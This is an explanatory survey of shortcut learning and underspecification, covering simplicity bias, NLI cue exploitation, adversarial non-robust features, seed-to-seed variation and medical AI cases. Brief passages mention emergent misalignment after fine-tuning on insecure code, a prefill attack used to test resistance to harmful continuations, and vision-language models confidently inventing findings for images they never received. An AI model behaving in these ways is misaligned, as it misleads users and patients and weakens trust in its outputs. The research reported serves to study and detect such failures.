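In a second experiment, networks relied on a simple cue even though more accurate ones were available, so the digit's slight advantage over the photograph can't explain this behaviour in general. The inputs were lists of numbers. One number was a simple cue that separated the two classes with a single cut-off, but noise limited its accuracy to 95%. The other numbers were complex cues, on which the classes alternated in seven bands, so each needed six cut-offs but separated the classes perfectly. Networks trained on the complex cues alone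 scored 100%. With the simple cue added, they scored about 95% and made no use of the complex cues. An extensive search over training settings didn't help.

This result is stronger than most in this literature because useful extra information made the networks less accurate on an ordinary held-out test. The networks' confidence also stayed the same when the complex cues contradicted the simple one, so a model may not seem unsure even when something is wrong.

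Networks do not generally ignore the intended features entirely. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, they learn the birds' own features but give them too little weight.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which feature a network favours when two predict the label equally well. They made images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in every combination, so they could control exactly which properties predicted the label. They then checked how well a simple linear readout could recover each property from a network's internal activity. Before training, colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour came to dominate. When shape and texture were equally predictive, shape dominated. In some cases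 the other feature was harder to recover after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

So the untrained network gave a good indication of which feature would dominate after training. The ranking of features conflicts with the original ImageNet result, where texture dominated shape. The two studies measured different things, since a readout measures what a network represents and a conflict test measures what it acts on. They also used different images, and a ranking from one set of images may not hold for another.

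In a further experiment, Hermann and Lampinen paired an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, with a harder one that needed more computation and agreed with the label 90% of the time. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the harder one even though it predicted the label less reliably, which fits what Shah and colleagues found.

Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found further influences on how networks represent features. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (2025), features that a network learns first tend to take up more of its internal representation, and simple features are usually learned first. Being more common in the data, or appearing at certain positions in a sequence, also increases a feature's share. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand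 narrows the gap between hard and easy features but doesn't close it, so learning order is only part of the explanation.

### Answering without reading the question

In language, the classic cases come from natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it, or doing neither. For the large datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote the hypotheses.

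Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that the workers had unintentionally left cues to the right answer. When asked to write a contradiction, they often used words like "nobody" and "never". A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not do the actual task, was right on about 67% of one major dataset (SNLI) and 53% of another (MultiNLI). Always giving the most common answer would have scored about a third.

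This shows that the data allowed a shortcut, but a model that sees both sentences might not take it. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether models were using a related shortcut, which is to answer "follows" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. This usually gives the right answer. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis follows in only half of them. For example, "The nurse was thanked by the driver" does not imply "the nurse thanked the driver". BERT, then a leading language model, scored about 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where the hypothesis did not follow, it was right less than 20% of the time.

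Both results are now out of date for the best systems, but researchers have developed the method further. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for such cues and, more importantly, distinguished whether a cue is present in the data from whether a model uses it. Their procedure has three main steps.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
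2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A language model edits the text to remove a pattern while keeping the correct answer the same, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

In a check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the right answer. On MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. RoBERTa also did better on HANS, with an overall accuracy of 74.5%, compared with about 52% for BERT, which is close to chance.

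Better pretraining didn't help in this way on a second task, detecting toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns found there involved words for identity groups, and both models used all ten when the researchers tested them jointly. Worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of identity and label where it did worst, was 55.7% for RoBERTa and 59.0% for BERT.

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so these results don't show how often current chatbots take such shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without testing any model, on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for evaluating the reward models used in chatbot training. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the preference label without exception. In the factual accuracy section, formatting was predictive. Data of this kind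 therefore still contains cues that a model could use as shortcuts.

### Useful features that people cannot see

A reader can understand cues like negation words and elephant skin once someone points them out, but some cues are harder to spot. Dagaev and colleagues planted a faint layer of noise over the image as a cue, and Geirhos and colleagues, in their survey of shortcuts, mention natural patterns of fine detail that are almost invisible to the eye.

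An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a model get it wrong. Many researchers had regarded the alterations as meaningless noise that happened to exploit a flaw in the model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, tested this view by building a training set out of adversarial examples.

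1. The researchers trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, and picked a target class at random, say "cat".
3. They adjusted the pixels, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights, until the network classified the picture as a cat. They capped the total change. Spread evenly, it comes to about two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, so the picture still looked like the same dog.
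4. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and put it in a new training set.
5. They trained a fresh network on this new set alone and tested it on normal, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the images in the new training set look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a fresh network trained on them scored 63.3% on normal photographs, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If the pixel changes had been meaningless, it should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing.

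A second version gives even stronger evidence. Instead of choosing targets at random, the researchers used the next class on the list as the target for each class, so all dogs got the same wrong label. Anything visibly dog-like in the training set was now paired with that label, and a network that had learned from it would misclassify normal dogs. The newly trained network still classified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly.

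Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the tiny changes contain patterns that correlate with the target class in ordinary photographs. They called these *non-robust features*, because they predict the label well but a small change can reverse them. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a network trained to resist such changes. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images resisted adversarial changes much better than usual, so the weakness depends on the data as well as the model.

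The journal *Distill* published a set of replies later that year. Gabriel Goh found that if some visible features had leaked into the new training set along with the invisible ones, this could explain part of the result with random targets, but not the result with shifted classes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but taught a new network nothing useful about normal photographs, so at least some adversarial examples are "just bugs". The original paper had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist, and its authors accepted the point.

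Eric Wallace's reply is perhaps the most interesting on what networks learn from a training set. He trained a network briefly, collected the training photographs it got wrong, and trained a second network on only those photographs, with the first network's wrong answers as labels. Although every label was incorrect and he had altered no pixels, the second network classified about half of the normal test photographs correctly. A model's mistakes evidently carry a good deal of information about what it has learned, and another model can learn from them. On this view, the original experiment is one case of a wider effect, in which one network acquires another's knowledge through labels that look wrong.

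The replies narrow the claim about adversarial examples, but its main lesson still holds. A designer could look through every picture in such a training set and have no idea what a network would learn from it. The usual advice to check the data for misleading cues therefore helps only with cues that the person checking can see.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Like the wolf-and-husky network, these experiments cannot show how often ordinary data contain misleading cues, and their conditions usually favour learning the cue. Colour identified every digit in Dagaev and colleagues' experiment, and the zero or one predicted the class perfectly in Shah and colleagues'. Natural correlations are often much weaker. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

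A strong correlation also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns, one of which was an "always" or "every" in the premise with a "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. This pattern raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. They also tested BERT on 13 word patterns that predicted whether a film review was positive, and it didn't rely on any of them enough to pass their test for reliance. Their explanation is that such words are part of what the task measures, so an edit that preserves the sentiment still leaves the model plenty of evidence for its prediction.

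The nine out of ten on MultiNLI is not a reliable estimate of how often models exploit natural cues, because those ten had passed a filter designed to find strong candidates. The search could also only find patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would have missed a shortcut based on topic or tone. Where patterns occurred together, the edits removed several at once, so the measured effect of each is an upper limit.

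A proper estimate would need a list of the features in the data, which natural datasets don't come with. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the use of partly artificial data in so many of these experiments to the lack of a general definition of "feature". Coloured digits are popular because everyone can agree on what their features are.

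Results from one kind of data may not hold for another. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial images. Disrupting shape hurt performance most on the photographs. The medical models depended more on colour, and the aerial ones on texture.

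## What happens when the same training is repeated

Researchers can test whether the data determine what a model learns, even without a list of the features in the dataset. They train the model several times with the same data, architecture and procedure, and change only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. This is a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. If the copies score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data, the designer's choices did not determine that behaviour.

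In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used this design on models for images, language and medicine. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. Underspecification is a problem when those models differ on a *stress test*, which measures a behaviour that the held-out test doesn't.

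Underspecification differs from cases where a misleading cue improves the held-out score, as colour would for the digits with partly wrong labels. Every copy would probably learn such a cue. When training is underspecified, a model that ignored the cue would score just as well, so some copies may use it and others may not.

Forecasting an epidemic is a simple example. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both pairs fit the early data, but the first implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and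 found that the starting value of *D* determined which forecast it produced. Epidemiologists solve this problem by using outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

### The spread on stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, changing only the random choices made during fine-tuning. The table gives the copies' average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical copy was from that average.

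| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not predict its score on the altered images. But the seed explains only a small part of these failures. Pixelation lowered the average score by 56 points, while a typical copy scored within 2 or 3 points of the average.

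The medical results vary in strength. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and sampling noise would not easily explain the extra variation. The researchers also checked ten copies of a skin-condition classifier for unusual variation on four skin types. Chance was an unlikely explanation for only one of the four (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence.

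A third medical model used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three kinds of network unit. They then shifted the recorded time of day in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary trial, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test, so that cue was not necessary for the original models' performance on it.

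### One hundred copies of BERT

The copies diverged most in a language experiment. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, always from the same pretrained weights. They varied only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

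They then tested the copies on HANS, a test set designed to detect models that judge by shared words. Results were fairly consistent in five of its six main categories. In the sixth, where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that only swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor"), it ranged from 0% to 66%. HANS has about 1,000 pairs of each such type, so luck in the choice of pairs would typically move a score by less than two points.

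Small differences on ordinary tests should be interpreted more cautiously. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's measured error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true error rate was 0.21 points. Most of the apparent variation came from the particular test questions. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its copies really did differ in quality.

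The 100 BERT copies seem to fall into two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group used syntax and had some success with the rearranged sentences, while the other treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words and failed badly. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that these groups also occupy separate *loss basins*, regions of weight settings where the loss stays low. This suggests that the seed helped select between two rules rather than merely adding noise to one.

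D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the pretraining. They pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned 20 copies from each run. The pretraining seed also affected performance on HANS and other stress tests. In a separate task, working out whom a pronoun referred to, all the copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But they differed in how closely their associations between gender and occupation followed the actual share of women in each job. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. The researchers conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, and that anyone comparing architectures should train each with several seeds.

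### Stages of one training run

Repeating the pretraining of a much larger model is expensive. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead compared checkpoints (versions of a model saved during a single training run) from two families of open language models. One of their prompts lists sums whose correct answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern gives the next number in the list. OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady during training.

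The researchers also fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same examples of insecure computer code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed examples. They measured the probability each model assigned to misaligned answers to general questions. This probability rose for some checkpoints and fell slightly for others, so an experimenter who used only one checkpoint could have concluded either that the fine-tuning raises it or that the fine-tuning lowers it.

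Later checkpoints have had more training and seen more text than earlier ones, so they differ in more than their random seed. But the text came in random order, so chance determined which documents fell between two neighbouring checkpoints. A single further training step barely changed the results, so the swings were not just step-to-step noise. Larger models chose the intended solution more often but still switched back and forth on harder tasks.

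These differences can persist after further training. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests and one that did badly, then gave both the same additional training. After training on mathematics, the better one scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the other scored 29.8%. After general training, the better one scored 53% and the other 21% on a test of resistance to attacks in which someone starts a harmful answer for the model to continue. Two checkpoints chosen at random would probably differ less.

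### Two networks for X-ray diffraction

In an October 2026 study, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University compared two networks that they had deliberately trained differently, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*. The task was to estimate the proportions of two crystalline phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. They trained both networks on ordinary photographs first and fine-tuned them on 250 real diffraction patterns last. In between, they also trained one network on simulated patterns.

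Both networks were highly accurate on conventional tests. Robustness tests and attention maps indicated that the network with the extra stage relied on Bragg reflections, the parts of the pattern that crystal structure produces, while the other relied on background texture and pixel noise. As with the BERT copies, conventional tests did not distinguish a physically sensible rule from a shortcut. Here, however, the difference probably came from a decision by the designers, which is encouraging for their ability to control what a network learns, although a comparison of two networks cannot rule out some influence from the seed.

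### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Models produced by repeating the same training can also disagree on cases just like the training data. Teney and colleagues call this *predictive multiplicity* and use *underspecification* for behaviour on other data. For example, two models that predict whether a bank's applicants will repay a loan could each be correct for 900 of the same 1,000 applicants, yet disagree on as many as 200 if they make their errors on different people.

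| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 860 | 40 |
| **Model A wrong** | 40 | 60 |

The models make opposite predictions about 80 people. If the models differ only in their seed, an arbitrary number determined how the bank treated those 80 people. For yes-or-no predictions, the number of disagreements is model A's errors plus model B's errors, minus twice the errors they share. Two models with 100 errors each could therefore disagree about anywhere from 0 to 200 people, so you can't tell from their accuracy alone how often they disagree.

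The reasons given to applicants can differ too. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They used standard methods to identify which details about a person had most affected each prediction. The explanations for the same person were often inconsistent or even contradictory across networks with similar accuracy.

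### How much the copies agree

Despite this variation, retrained copies are far more alike than models with unrelated errors would be. On average, two of the 100 BERT copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the standard test examples and disagreed on 6.9%. If two models with 84% accuracy made their errors independently, one would be right and the other wrong on about 27% of examples.

McCoy and colleagues also found that all 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples and all 100 were wrong on 526. Some of the 526 arguably have incorrect labels, and others require counting or knowledge of the world, so part of the agreement comes from the test itself. The copies also started from the same pretrained weights.

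The ResNet-50 copies had no such common start, but they also shared many errors. On average, two copies disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they agreed on 84.0%. Both can have been right on at most 75.9%, their average accuracy, so they chose the same wrong label, out of 1,000 possible ones, on at least 8%. The same calculation gives at least 23% for the unfamiliar images in ObjectNet.

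Teney and colleagues likewise note that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that the feature easiest to recover from the untrained model tended to dominate after training. If an architecture makes some features easier to use, a new seed is unlikely to change that.

Together, these findings suggest that the data, the architecture and any pretraining narrow the outcome to a set of similar functions, and that the seed determines which one training produces. How much the seed matters depends on whether those functions differ in a behaviour the designer cares about. Almost any BERT copy would be adequate for the standard MultiNLI test, but not for sentences with subject and object swapped. Even on those sentences, the copies shared a bias, since the best one was right only 66% of the time when guessing would give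 50%.

Disagreement between copies is therefore good evidence that the training setup did not fully determine what they learned, but agreement does little to show that they learned the intended function. In the experiment that paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks, all four standard networks ignored the photographs, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the shortcut. Changing only the seed also produces just a small part of the range of models that a training setup allows. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying other choices made for convenience, such as the size of each training step, would reveal many more models with equal held-out scores.

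### Averaging over the copies

One remedy is to train several copies and average their outputs, which makes an *ensemble*. Averaging cancels errors that differ from copy to copy but leaves the errors they share. Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as a warning, and Ley and colleagues cite earlier ensembles that give no answer when their members disagree. If the bank sent its 80 disputed applicants to a human, the models' error rate on the other 920 would be 6.5% instead of 10%. The remaining 60 errors could not be found by comparing the two models, because both make them.

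On a stress test, averaging copies can do worse than using one well-chosen copy. Suppose 60 of 100 copies judge sentence pairs by shared words and 40 by syntax. A majority vote would get every misleading pair wrong, even though 40 copies would get it right. D'Amour and colleagues make the same point in general terms and recommend selecting models by the behaviour that the application requires. This is hard because their language models' scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly related. A copy that does well on HANS may be no better than average at handling spelling errors, so the designer has to test for each requirement separately.

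Averaging has had partial success. Ley and colleagues found that averaging across networks made explanations more consistent without reducing accuracy, but that simple averaging could require an impractically large number of networks. To need fewer, they also averaged over copies of each network with small random changes to its weights. A consistent explanation may still describe a shortcut that all the networks share. Wen and colleagues averaged the weights of five checkpoints instead of their outputs. This reduced but did not remove the swings between pattern-matching and calculation.

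Teney and colleagues try to make the copies differ more before combining them. They train several models together and penalize any two that respond to the same small changes in an input. A second penalty discourages responses to changes that would not occur in natural images, since otherwise the models could differ only in how they respond to those changes. The resulting models use features that ordinary training misses, and combining selected features into one model improves performance on shifted data. Someone still has to choose which features to keep, using examples from the new setting or expert knowledge of the task.

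## Cases from medical AI

The best-documented natural cases of shortcuts come from medicine, partly because someone eventually checks the models' answers. A laboratory test can confirm or refute an infection that a model reported on an X-ray, and a disease that a model missed often becomes apparent later. Hospitals also differ in their scanners, their patients and the marks they put on images, so moving a model from one hospital to another produces a natural distribution shift. Outsiders can also test models on public collections of scans or on the records of hospitals that use them. These conditions make shortcuts easier to find, so the number of published cases does not show that shortcuts are more common in medicine than elsewhere.

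### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The earlier groups had often taken all their images of COVID-19 patients from one source and all their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicts the label perfectly, as colour did for the coloured digits.

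They copied this practice in the first of their two datasets, taking 408 positive images from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. They intended the second dataset to be fairer, and took its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. But the negative images still came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

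DeGrave and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on each dataset, then tested it on held-out images from that dataset and on images from the other. They report that both networks had an AUROC above 0.99 on the held-out images, but scored only 0.76 and 0.70 when tested on the other dataset. Guessing scores 0.5, so both networks, including the one trained on the supposedly fairer dataset, lost between 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

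The researchers tested some explanations other than a shortcut for the fall in performance. Simpler models did no better on images from the other source, so excess capacity was not the cause. Scientific papers may favour striking cases, which would make the Spanish images harder to classify than those from papers. But the fall remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the image.

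They then traced the shortcuts in three steps.

1. They made saliency maps of individual X-rays. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's edges.
2. They trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but it also often added or removed the side markers and altered the borders. The original networks usually gave the altered images the opposite label.
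3. They edited X-rays by hand and measured how the output changed.

The third step gives the strongest evidence, because it does not rely on heat maps being accurate. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Of 1,000 random patches swapped in the same way, only four had a larger effect. The positive image's probability fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the network used the marker but did not depend on it alone. In another negative image, the researchers moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by more than 600, though the network still classified the image as negative.

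According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models. Other groups had published instructions for training their models but not the models themselves, so the team trained many versions to allow for chance differences between runs. Janizek said that the choice of architecture had a limited effect, while changing the data had a large one. The team's main advice was for every hospital in a study to contribute both positive and negative images.

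### Shortcuts that work in more than one hospital

The scores of 0.70 and 0.76 are not reliable measures of medical skill either, because a shortcut can work at both sources. Suppose staff at two hospitals X-ray 70% of COVID-19 patients from the front, as they often do when someone is too ill to stand, but only 20% of other patients. A model that recognised only the direction of the X-ray would have an AUROC of 0.75 at both hospitals, so an external test would show no fall in performance.

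DeGrave and colleagues showed that this could happen with their data. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, and these reached an AUROC of at least 0.949 on images from the other source. The patient's position in the frame also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The size of the fall in performance and the shared cues make this a reasonable inference, but they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed.

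John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays could rely on the hospital an image came from. This cue helps whenever pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another. Testing on held-out images from the same hospitals would not expose this reliance.

A later study chose labels that an X-ray should not reveal. It used more than 25,000 knee X-rays, according to Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer*, and Dartmouth Health reports that the models could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or ate refried beans. Eating beans does not leave a mark on the knee, so the models presumably used another feature that varied with diet. Murphy's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the researchers could not tell whether the subtle patterns were real correlations or coincidences. The researchers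 warn that "deep learning was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing". A successful prediction is therefore weak evidence that a scan contains the medical information named in the label.

Some shortcuts are medically sensible but useless for the task. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is a good sign that the patient has had a collapsed lung. A model that relies on drains will find patients doctors have already treated and may miss those who still need a diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the documented cases of shortcut learning, along with hip-fracture labels that could be predicted from the model of scanner used.

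### Models that answer without the image

Newer medical systems often combine an image with a written question, and the question itself can contain cues to the answer. In natural language inference, a classifier could often find the right answer without the premise. Similarly, models can answer some questions in tests of medical vision without the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 medical and non-medical subjects without supplying the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in model evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five types of missing medical image, 200 times each. It named diseases much more often than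 it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and its common answers included melanoma and a heart attack that would need immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the images were missing. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% on questions with four options, guessing alone would keep 42% of that score. In a second experiment, which avoids this difficulty, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. Given only the text of held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark's wording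 evidently contained enough cues for supervised learning to exploit.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. Average accuracy was 62.63% with everything supplied, 53.96% without the image and 29.71% with only the answer options. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, which are cues familiar from school exams. Editing the options to remove this difference lowered accuracy by 6.58 percentage points.

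A model that can answer questions without an image may still use one when it is available. To test this, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. They audited eight systems with openly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. The correct answer for the new X-ray was sometimes the same as for the original and sometimes the opposite. The table gives results for seven of the systems. The last two columns cover only questions about findings that the system had answered correctly before the swap.

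| System | Input | Accuracy | Changed answer when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed answer when the correct answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | image and question | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | image and question | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | image and question | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | image and question | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
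| LLaVA-Med-7B | image and question | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | question only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | image only | 72.2% (on fewer questions) | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not they should have. Both scored lower than a model that never received an X-ray. The other three multimodal models used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one that made those answers wrong.

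A model that uses every X-ray but often misreads it will also keep many of its correct answers after a reversing swap, so these models did not necessarily ignore the image in half of the cases. The RAD-DINO classifier kept 40.5% of its correct answers after such a swap, even though it had no question text to rely on. The swap is good at identifying models that never use the image, but for other models it does not separate reliance on other cues from inaccuracy. In a separate test of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

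Swapping the whole X-ray also changes the patient's anatomy and the view. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, instead used software to erase only a lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, and fill the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion alone. Their images came from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT.

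Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, gave the right answer on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images with lesions. When the lesion was removed, they still reported it on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images. They also reported findings on 9.0% to 30.9% of images that had never contained a lesion, taken from the same types of scan, but on none of the blank grey images.

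The models may have relied on the surrounding tissue, or on traces of the lesion that the software left behind. The second possibility is a serious concern because specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures they reviewed. On those 20, however, the models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). A small model that the researchers trained on edited images reported only 9.6% of erased lesions in the main test. But it did no better than the model it was built from on unedited pairs of colonoscopy pictures, one with a polyp and one without, so it had learned to handle the edited images without improving at the real task.

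### Predicting sepsis in hospitals

Most of these studies tested models outside routine care. The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, runs in the electronic record systems of hundreds of American hospitals, where it scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells the record system, released the first version in 2018. The model performed poorly in several external validations, with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

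*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons, including the use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert based on that order may tell them little they don't know. This resembles a shortcut that training might find in an image's pixels, but the designers of this model, a form of logistic regression, chose the input themselves.

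Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The second version outperformed the first at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

| Health system | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
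|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Catching the same share of sepsis cases at both sites would require an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Even at the site where the smallest share of alerts were false, about three in four flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

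A model can perform poorly at a new hospital without using a shortcut, since even a model that relied only on sound medical signs could do worse where patients are harder to tell apart. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, half of the patients left within about five hours, and people well enough to go home so soon may be easy to distinguish from people with sepsis. Hospitals also differ in when they take blood tests and how they record them. Showing that a model uses a shortcut requires an experiment that changes the suspected cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. The sepsis validations measured the model's performance but did not test which features it used.

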